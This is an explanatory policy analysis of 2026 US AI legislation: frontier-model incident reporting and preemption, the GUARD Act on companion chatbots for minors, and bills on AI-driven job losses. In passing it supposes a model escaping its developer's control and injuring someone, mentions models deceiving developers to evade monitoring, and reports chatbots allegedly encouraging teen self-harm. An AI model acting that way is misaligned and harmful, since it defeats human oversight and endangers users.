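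In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no license, and the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first, and a court reviews the final order later. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

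Two House proposals of November 19, a revision by Trahan and an outline for a SAFE AI Act, would instead keep stricter state laws in force. Democrats had just won both chambers, so Trahan probably had less reason to offer House Republicans preemption in exchange for their votes. The Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto still give Republicans considerable leverage over any final text. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought a federal standard had become possible.

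### One reporting deadline under each design

These designs differ, for example, in how long they give a company to report an incident. If a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone before engineers shut it down, the 24-hour rule for immediate threats to life does not apply because the danger is over. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the New York and Illinois laws then give the company 72 hours to report, while California gives it 15 days.

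Suppose also that New York later decides three days is too long and shortens its deadline to 24 hours.

| Design | Federal deadline | New York's 72-hour rule | A later 24-hour rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws alone | None | Applies | Applies |
| House ban of 2025 | None | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| June draft | 15 days | Probably blocked for three years | Probably blocked for three years |
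| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Gives way to an equal federal rule | Blocked with no end date |
| Federal floor of 72 hours | 72 hours | Applies | Applies |

The June draft would have imposed California's deadline on New York, giving the company 12 more days to report an incident. The sponsors fixed that in July by adopting New York's deadline for the whole country, so Californians would hear of incidents sooner than their own law requires. The FRONTIER Act matches the strictest of the three states as of 2026, but it would still prevent New York from ever going further, even if models became much more dangerous.

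The federal floor in the last row is the principle behind the November proposals, with a 72-hour deadline added to make the comparison fair. The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill are harder to place in the table. A duty of care does not by itself set a deadline, so if the Senate overrode New York's, the result would depend on whether the same law set a new one. Under Anthropic's bill, the result would depend on the wording that the company promised to rewrite.

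The FRONTIER Act has a gap that the table doesn't show. Companies would send their 72-hour reports through a confidential federal system, which the government would have 180 days to build, but New York's rule would lose its force on the day the president signed the bill. If the accident happened after the signing but before the system was ready, the company might have no working deadline.

The reporting deadline is also only one measure of strictness. The state laws generally require a report only after actual harm, such as an injury, or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule on deception, but it would also require a company to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt. The federal rule might therefore be stricter than New York's in one respect and no stricter in another. A federal floor would let New York keep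 its rule, but companies would have to follow both.

### The case for uniformity

The industry complains about that double burden, as Sam Altman did to the Senate in 2025, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took up the point. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". Earlier, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan had also argued that a national framework would help the United States shape international standards before other countries did.

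The patchwork of state laws on catastrophic risk is rather small so far. Three states have such laws, and they are so similar that the June draft borrowed some of its text almost word for word from California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington research institute, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones close to what the companies already did had become law. The remaining differences are easy to comply with. Reporting deadlines, for example, range from 72 hours to 15 days, so a company that reports within 72 hours everywhere meets all three states' deadlines.

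These laws also place little burden on start-ups, whose difficulties Trump raised first in his order. They apply to models trained with enormous computing power, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenues. The argument about start-ups is stronger against California's law on training data, which has no size threshold and so also covers small companies and open-source developers. Congress could exempt small developers from that law without stopping New York from requiring faster reports from the largest companies.

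The better case for a national law is that federal regulators could oversee AI companies more competently than states can. Bullock argued that Illinois, whose law requires outside audits, cannot run a serious auditing system for companies in other states. The companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient, and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules against this. The Commerce Department has long experience with such rules. Bullock also noted that Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies California's law with a minimal safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Federal regulators could demand one if Congress let them set minimum standards.

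These arguments support federal rules but don't require a ceiling that blocks stronger state laws. They also depend on the Commerce Department using its powers, and Bullock himself doubted that Howard Lutnick, the secretary, would make it a priority. If federal law were only a floor and the department did little, the state laws would still apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties, but states could not pass stronger laws to make up for weak federal regulations.

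Obernolte's side replies that Republicans who want preemption have little reason to vote for new federal duties under a floor, which gives them nothing in return. The June draft existed only because each sponsor gave up something. The main uncertainty about the November proposals is whether a floor can pass without such a trade.

### Where the populists stand

Hawley, Blackburn, Sanders and Warren were all among the 99 senators who voted to strike the 2025 ban. The ban would have put almost no federal rules in place of state laws, so voting against it did not commit them to opposing every kind of preemption.

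Blackburn is the clearest example of a politician who opposes preemption only conditionally. In 2025 she wanted federal protections in place first, and she has since proposed her own national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

DeSantis comes closest to opposing preemption in principle. He fought the attempt to put it in the defense bill and says Florida has the right to pass its own AI bill of rights. A strict federal ceiling would take away that right just as a lax one would. Hawley also opposed putting preemption in the defense bill, but his own AI bills are national, so he plainly accepts federal rules. His record fits support for a federal minimum that states can exceed better than a belief that AI should be left to the states.

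Bannon is not much of a defender of states' rights either. His allies attacked the 2025 ban as an "amnesty" for large technology companies, and he now wants the president to restrict them directly. Both positions are consistent with strong national control. He would have more reason to dislike the FRONTIER Act's limits on the president than its limits on New York.

On the left, Sanders and Casar want a national pause on advanced AI, which would be stricter than any law a state has passed. Casar also plans national bans on surveillance pricing and wage-setting by AI. If Congress enacted the pause, they would lose little by letting it override state laws on the same subject. They therefore probably object to preemption with weak federal rules, the only kind Republican leaders have offered.

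Warren's record suggests she would probably not accept a federal AI law that stopped states from adding stronger protections. She helped set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under a 2010 law that lets states protect consumers more strongly than the federal government does, and she has long worked with that arrangement in finance.

Even if most of these critics would accept a strong enough federal law, they would still have to agree on its contents, and the two camps remain divided over laws like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. They would have to settle that dispute before backing a federal ceiling, because states could not add anything Congress left out. With a floor they could postpone it, as they did with the 2025 vote. A floor is therefore the easiest kind of federal law for both camps to support, but the least useful to a company that wants a single set of rules.

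## Chatbots and children: the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would set a federal floor of this kind, because states could still enforce any law that protects users at least as well. Josh Hawley wrote it with Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, to keep minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. They introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, six weeks after three parents testified at a Senate hearing about what had happened to their children.

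### The hearing and the lawsuits

Hawley chaired the hearing on September 16, 2025, as head of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime. In *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’*, Lima-Strong (2025) called it the first major hearing by US lawmakers on chatbot safety.

Matthew Raine, a father from California, spoke about his son Adam, who took his own life that April at the age of 16. Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*, blamed Adam's death on months of conversations with ChatGPT. He and his wife had sued OpenAI a few weeks earlier. Raine accused the company of putting speed and market share ahead of young people's safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025). OpenAI later denied in court that it was responsible for Adam's death.

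Megan Garcia, who had campaigned against the ban on state AI laws, told the senators about her son, who died after using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. "The goal was never safety," she said. "It was to win a race for profit." A mother who testified as Jane Doe said her son began harming himself after using the same app, which was rated 12 and over in Apple's store. CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk* reported that both women had sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. On the day of the hearing, another family sued Character.AI over the suicide of a 13-year-old. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. The agreement does not establish whether the chatbot caused those deaths.

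The other two witnesses came from Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association. According to IAPP, all five wanted some form of safety testing for chatbots, and possibly age checks. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes age checks but no safety testing.

Keesing and Sunderland (2025), of the reform group Issue One, cited Common Sense Media findings that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that roughly one in three relied on companions for social interaction or relationships. They also wrote that many teenagers find conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with friends.

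### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) treats anyone under 18 as a minor. The version that the Judiciary Committee approved defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained personal relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The chatbot must also show lasting affection for the user, take part in exchanges in which the user discloses emotions, or keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

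Companies could not let a minor use such a companion, even with a parent's permission. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, they would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove their age before they started, and companies would have to repeat the checks periodically. A company could accept government identification, age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system, or any other "commercially reasonable" proof, but not just a birth date typed in by the user.

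Other duties would apply to all chatbots except those limited to a narrow purpose. Every conversation would have to begin with a notice that the user is talking to an AI system. A chatbot could not claim to be human or a licensed professional, and it would have to remind users regularly that it provides no medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

The bill would also make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it draws minors into sexually explicit conduct or pushes them toward suicide, self-harm or violence. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term. Breaking the rules on age checks, disclosures or companions would carry a civil penalty of up to the same amount per violation. The US attorney general could seek those civil penalties. State attorneys general could only ask a court to stop the violation, and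 families would gain no new right to sue.

Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, a general assistant, and it is unclear whether it would count as a companion. It does not normally pose as a character, but people tell it about their feelings, and a court might decide that its replies simulate an emotional interaction. If ChatGPT did not count, the ban would not have stopped him from using it, though the criminal offense could still have applied to OpenAI.

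Hawley's original bill was much broader. It required an age check for every chatbot account, including one used only for homework, and a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot was not human. It also classed any chatbot designed to encourage friendship or "therapeutic communication" as a companion. The committee dropped all of this and restricted the attorney general's power to write further rules, but it raised the maximum penalties from $100,000. The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reported after the vote that all chatbots would have to verify a user's age, but only the original bill required this.

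### Sponsors and status

By May 2026 the bill had 20 sponsors, according to the official U.S. Senate record.

| Party | Sponsors |
| --- | --- |
| Republicans (7) | Hawley, Blackburn, Britt, Cotton, Lankford, Lee, Ricketts |
| Democrats (13) | Blumenthal, Coons, Cortez Masto, Durbin, Gallego, Gillibrand, Hassan, Kaine, Kelly, Murphy, Warner, Welch, Whitehouse |

Neither Bernie Sanders nor Elizabeth Warren is a sponsor, so the bill's Democratic sponsors are mostly from the party's mainstream. Sanders and Warren may still support the bill, since senators often support bills they have not sponsored.

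The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched. Hawley said in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Ted Cruz sits on the committee, so its unanimous vote does not indicate general support for AI regulation. Senators also find it easier to advance a child-safety bill in front of those parents than to give it scarce floor time.

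Katie Britt of Alabama, a lead Republican sponsor, asked the leaders of both parties to bring the bill to the floor quickly, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, but the full Senate had not voted on it by early December. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version on the day of the committee vote. CongressDocket, an independent tracker, listed no action on the House version after its referral to two committees that same day (*GUARD Act*, 2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

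In late June, the House overwhelmingly passed a package of online child-safety measures, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots.

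### Texas and California

States moved faster than Congress. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August. Republican-led Texas and Democratic-led California had already passed laws in 2025 that took effect on January 1, 2026. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act is a general AI law with some provisions on children, while California's SB 243 covers only companion chatbots.

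| | Texas | California | GUARD Act (committee version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companions for minors | No restriction | Allowed, with a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | Banned |
| Proof of age | None | None | Required for companions |
| Self-harm | Illegal to build or deploy AI that intentionally encourages it | Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users | Crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it pushes minors toward it |
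| Sexual content | Illegal to build a chatbot that intentionally imitates a child in sexual conversations | Companies must take reasonable steps to keep explicit images from known minors | Crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it exposes minors to it |
| Who can sue | State attorney general, after giving 60 days to fix the problem | Injured users | US attorney general, and states for court orders only |

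Liability in Texas depends almost entirely on intent, so a company that ignored repeated warnings that its chatbot encouraged self-harm, but never meant it to, would probably escape liability there. Under the GUARD Act, the same company could be guilty of reckless disregard. If the company had no procedure for suicidal users, a family in California could claim the greater of its actual losses or $1,000 per violation without proving intent.

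The Republican senator's GUARD Act would restrict minors' access to companion chatbots more than California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, would. On the day he signed California's law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations, because he feared it might amount to a total ban for minors. The state laws themselves look like the expected contrast, in which a Republican state punishes bad actors and a Democratic one regulates how companies design their products.

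California's law would probably survive the GUARD Act, because a company could bar minors from its companions and still follow California's procedure for suicidal adults. The three-hour reminders for minors, however, would apply to few users.

Technology companies have also tried to shape the state rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that they were working to get some of their key products exempted. An obvious way to do that is through the definition of a companion.

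### Privacy, speech and useful tools

A company cannot keep minors out without asking adults to prove their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that millions of Americans have no current government identification or account at a major bank, and that others will give up chatbots rather than hand over these records. In *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Nicastro (2026) warned that companies could connect people's conversations to their verified identities. He was describing the original bill, but the risk remains for companion chatbots, because people may tell them things they would tell nobody else.

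The sponsors tried to meet this objection in the bill. Companies could collect only the data they needed to check age or comply with the law, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not sell or share it. They could not hire a verification firm based in China or certain other hostile countries. These are sensible limits, but a company could keep the data for as long as it reasonably needed to show compliance, and the data could still be stolen during that time.

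EFF also argues that the bill burdens the right to speak, read and interact online. The sponsors wrote into the bill that protecting children from AI companions is a "compelling governmental interest", which the government must show when a court applies its strictest test to a limit on speech. The government would also have to show that the ban was narrowly drawn. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring proof of age on pornographic websites, using a more lenient test because states may keep such material from minors. That ruling helps the sponsors defend restrictions on sexual chatbots much more than restrictions on merely affectionate ones.

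Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025, early in Garcia's suit, a federal judge declined to rule that they are. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to expect a legal challenge, since the committee's version adds a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it.

The bill's critics have already won considerable narrowing of its scope. EFF had warned that the original definitions could cover search-engine summaries and would "easily sweep in" ChatGPT. It welcomed the narrower text but thought that a customer service chatbot trained to respond kindly to frustration might still count as a companion. This example is not very convincing, because the bill exempts chatbots that cannot discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose. EFF's argument about incentives is more convincing. A small developer facing a penalty of $250,000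 per violation may well block all young users, or remove features, to avoid the risk of losing in court.

Supporters, however, argue that chatbots need safeguards because they can do so much. Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future, quoted by Representative Moore's office (2026), said that one chatbot can be a tutor, confidant, therapist and companion around the clock, which makes safeguards "more necessary, not less".

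EFF describes children who might benefit from chatbots, such as an isolated teenager who practices conversation with one and a younger child whose parent sets up an AI storyteller while on military deployment. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, wants lawmakers to require transparency and targeted safeguards and to give parents better controls. But Blumenthal told the committee that social media had taught him not to rely on companies to regulate themselves, and said, "I'm done with 'trust us'", according to his office in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

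Character.AI has since voluntarily done much of what the bill would require. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. A ban is therefore workable for at least one large company, but Character.AI could reverse its decision, and its competitors don't have to do the same.

### Parents, companies and the courts

Hawley and Blumenthal stress different things. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a summary from Hawley's office, puts "abusive sexual content" first, while Blumenthal talks mainly about companies that he says nobody should trust. This difference could suggest that the right wants to protect parental authority, that the left wants to control corporate design, and that each would write a different law on its own.

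The bills do not divide by party over how much say parents should have. The GUARD Act, whose main author is a conservative Republican, gives parents none, so a mother who thought a companion chatbot was good for her 17-year-old could not consent to it. The bills that do rely on parents also have sponsors from both parties. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced one in June, which Curtis said would give priority to safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

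The choice is between a ban and parental controls, and it splits both parties. Parental controls would not satisfy every critic of the ban. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objected on EFF's behalf to the CHATBOT Act because the federal government would prescribe how parents supervise their teenagers' use of AI.

Hawley is also close to the left on liability, and his position on lawsuits is closer to California's law than to Texas's. In November 2026 he and Dick Durbin of Illinois, a retiring Democrat, introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. "They slam the courthouse door shut in their faces," Hawley said of the gaming platform Roblox, whose spokesperson replied that a legal position on arbitration does not measure a company's safety record. A separate Hawley–Durbin bill would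 let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that this second bill was in a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill, which gives it a better chance of passing in December than the GUARD Act has.

Sexual content could still divide the two sides, because they disagree about what harms children. When Blackburn and Blumenthal proposed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill about social media, LGBT groups feared that conservative state attorneys general would use it against material on sexuality and gender. Several of those groups dropped their opposition in 2024, after the sponsors removed the states' power to enforce the bill's broadest duty. The GUARD Act leaves less room for that dispute, because its criminal offense relies on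 existing federal definitions of sexually explicit conduct and state attorneys general could not enforce that offense.

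## Job losses: the Hawley–Warner reporting bill and Sanders's proposals for workers

A week after introducing the GUARD Act, Josh Hawley introduced a bill on AI and employment with Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. It would require large employers to tell the government when they replace workers with AI, but it would not stop any company from doing so. Bernie Sanders shares Hawley's fear of mass unemployment and wants to go much further, by changing who owns and runs the companies.

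### What employers would report

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would cover every publicly traded company and federal agency. The labor secretary would have 180 days to decide which other companies to include, based on factors such as their workforce, revenue and industry.

The Hawley–Warner bill would require an employer to report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures unemployment, within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The employer would report how many people it had laid off because AI replaced or automated their work, how many it had hired because of AI, how many recently occupied posts it had decided not to fill, and how many workers it was retraining. The bureau would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end, and twice a year it would analyze the net effect on jobs.

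The bill sets no penalty for an employer that fails to report, although existing law makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency.

Hawley and Warner introduced the bill on November 5, 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee, according to the Senate record. Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford of Nevada and Sara Jacobs of California, introduced a House version in June 2026 with James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still listed the proposal among the bills before Congress on December 3. Like the GUARD Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

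### When did AI cause a layoff?

An employer would have to count layoffs "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define.

Suppose Harborline, an invented insurer, employs 400 claims clerks who each handle 100 claims a month, for a total of 40,000. It gives them an AI tool that drafts decisions, and each clerk can now handle 125. In the same quarter, Harborline loses customers, and claims fall to 35,000 a month. It now needs only 280 clerks. The company does not replace 30 clerks who resign, and it lays off another 90.

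At the old pace of work, losing the customers would have cut the staff to 350, which leaves AI responsible for the other 70 of the 120 lost jobs. If Harborline counts the tool's effect first, AI alone would have cut the staff to 320, making it responsible for 80. The company must also decide whether AI or the loss of customers eliminated the jobs of the 30 clerks who resigned. Depending on these choices, AI caused between 40 and 80 of the 90 layoffs. A cautious lawyer might advise reporting none, because the tool makes clerks faster and has not taken over anyone's functions. A manager could defend reporting all 90, because AI played a substantial part in the whole reorganization.

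Harborline's executives can choose whichever of these answers suits them without lying. Investors would probably rather hear that a company is automating than that it is losing customers, while workers and the public may prefer to hear that it is losing customers.

Since 2025, New York has required employers that file mass-layoff notices to disclose whether the layoffs were related to AI. Giella reported that no notice had cited AI in the year since the change. Yet in the first eleven months of 2026, employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The two counts cover different employers, but companies seem much more willing to cite AI in an announcement than on a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what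 counts.

Hawley and Warner's bill covers jobs that companies leave empty, which layoff counts miss, but only if someone held the job during the previous quarter. If Harborline usually hired 20 graduates each summer and hired none this year, it might have nothing to report.

Meanwhile, states are adding their own rules. California passed a law in September 2026 that will require employers, starting in July 2027, to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would impose a broader reporting duty on private employers, and in August the bill's sponsors were urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

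### Sanders's 100 million jobs

A month before Hawley and Warner introduced their bill, Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). The report estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, or about three in five. These included 89% of jobs in fast food and counter work, 64% in accounting and 47% in truck driving.

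To get these numbers, the staff asked ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called the work a "ChatGPT-based analysis".

This is a poor way to forecast employment, because it relies on a chatbot's guesses about tasks rather than measurements, and the staff did not show that the same method would have predicted past job losses. Automating tasks also may not eliminate jobs. If AI does most of an accountant's routine work, the firm may dismiss accountants, or it may charge less and take on more clients. Some of the results look odd. For example, ChatGPT put teaching assistants, who spend much of the day looking after children in person, at greater risk than software developers.

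The staff admitted much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They presented the total as one possible future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The total is best read as a rough upper bound on what companies might try to automate.

Professional forecasters give far lower numbers, though even these would mean hardship for millions of people. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, or roughly 15 million people. The McKinsey Global Institute projected that 6 million to 16 million might have to change occupations by 2035.

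In a statement published by Sen. Mark Warner (2025), Hawley said that "experts project" unemployment of 10–20% within five years. This closely matches a May 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Sanders's staff also cited that warning, so both camps rely partly on a forecast from one of the executives they distrust.

### The labor market in late 2026

Unemployment has since fallen, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

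The falling unemployment rate makes the labor market look healthier than it is. Slightly fewer Americans had jobs than in November 2025, and the rate fell because about a million people left the labor force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Wages grew 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, which is not what one would expect if employers were competing hard for workers. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that one economist nevertheless called the figures "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wanted a job had one.

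AI probably pushed few of those million people out of the labor force, where the unemployment rate would not count them. The number of people who wanted a job but were not looking for one fell by 547,000 in November, and only 328,000 had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labor force.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with 1.6 million total layoffs in September 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include such effects, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. The bank also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers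 was 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Challenger's figures show that the reasons employers give for job cuts are weak evidence of the actual causes. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October, although the technology had not become less capable. A few large announcements and executives' choices about which reason to give probably explain most of the swing. AI returned as a stated reason in November, this time among insurers and makers of consumer products. Even so, Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put announced cuts for all reasons at 692,510 through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quoted Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, on the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that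 in the labor data".

The evidence of harm is stronger for particular groups. Goldman found weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Young technology workers have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers overall. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cited a Stanford study from August which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. These are largely people whom companies never hired, and the Hawley–Warner bill would mostly not cover them.

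### Why the losses may be small, or late

Some skeptics expect AI to change jobs more than it eliminates them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says AI is doing more of the core task in people's work, while people spend more time checking and supervising it. Experts interviewed for Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) also thought that changes in workers' tasks might be a bigger effect than mass unemployment. Amodei has moved partly toward this view and now says that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job".

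Goldman's economists forecast another year in which companies neither hire nor fire much, followed by more displacement by AI (*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg, 2026). They point out that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterward. If AI follows the same pattern, low unemployment in a growing economy is little help in predicting what will happen in the next recession.

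Hawley's claim that AI is "already replacing American workers" is therefore true of some occupations, but the data from late 2026 do not show a current jobs crisis, nor do they rule out a future one. Goldman's forecast is a good reason to start collecting data before a recession, to give the government a baseline. The bill's main weakness is that company reports would be hardest to interpret during a recession, when Congress most needed them, because many companies would, like Harborline, be losing business and automating at the same time.

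### A shorter week, a robot tax and seats on the board

Sanders does not think workers should wait for better data. His staff argued that American productivity had risen 150% since 1973 while the average worker's weekly pay, after inflation, had fallen nearly $30. On this view, AI would only speed up a fifty-year trend. Most of his remedies predate the current AI boom.

Sanders would cut the standard working week from 40 hours to 32 with no loss of pay, so employers would pay 25% more for each hour of work. If AI makes each hour at least 25% more productive, employers can afford this, and workers get their share of the gain as free time. Where AI has not yet raised productivity that much, as in most restaurants and nursing homes, the rule would raise costs and give employers a stronger reason to automate.

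Sanders wants a "robot tax", an excise tax on the AI and automation that large corporations use, with the revenue going to workers harmed by the technology. The government would have to define what it was taxing, which is at least as hard as defining an AI layoff. His staff also proposed the simpler step of ending the tax breaks that let companies write off machines and software faster than they wear out. They estimate that this would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. It wouldn't require the government to define a robot, but it would also raise the cost of investments that have nothing to do with replacing people.

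Greg Casar has proposed a tax that is easier to measure. In August 2026 he introduced a bill with Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, both Democrats (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure and bill for use. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The tax would apply equally to a company that uses AI to replace its clerks and a clinic that uses it to help its nurses.

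Sanders's other remedies concern control. Workers at large corporations would elect at least 45% of the board, roughly as in Germany, and would receive at least 20% of the company's stock over ten years. People who lost their jobs to AI would get severance in shares. He also wants to more than double union membership and repeal the 1947 law that allows states to ban contracts requiring workers to pay union fees. With 45% of the seats, workers could not outvote the shareholders' directors, but they would hear about an automation plan before it was final. (His separate plan for a public wealth fund would give shares to the public as a whole.)

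### Truck drivers, unions and visas

Hawley wants to reserve some jobs for people. In September 2025 he drafted a bill requiring a "human safety operator" behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle, according to Reason's *MAGA Conservatives, Unions Want To Crush Driverless Trucks* (2025). He called driverless cars unsafe and was open about wanting to protect drivers' jobs. In June 2026 he told the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, that Congress should bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers.

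Requiring a person in the cab is a stronger rule than anything Sanders's staff proposed for a single occupation. It avoids the problem of attribution, because an inspector can see whether someone is there. But it would also give up most of the savings from a driverless truck, and any safety gains if the truck turns out to drive better without a person. The Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future*, an opinion article, argued that such mandates are really meant to protect existing jobs from new technology. Legislators have also been reluctant to adopt them. Two Texas bills to require human operators failed, and the highway bill before Congress in June 2026 would have set a federal safety standard for autonomous trucks, according to Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026).

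The Teamsters answer that companies want these trucks mainly to eliminate labor costs. They added, in a statement to lawmakers quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line, that driving is the most common job for American men without a college degree. Sanders's staff found support for the union's claim in the companies' presentations to investors. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, promised to cut customers' driver costs by 24–40% and listed "no workers compensation" as an advantage.

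The AFL-CIO emphasizes bargaining and notice more than a ban. Its California federation sponsored the state's new layoff law, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the aim was to keep AI under human control, limit surveillance and "put workers first". Some unions have already negotiated contracts that provide what Hawley wants Congress to enact. Dockworkers on both coasts, for example, won protections against losing their jobs to automation.

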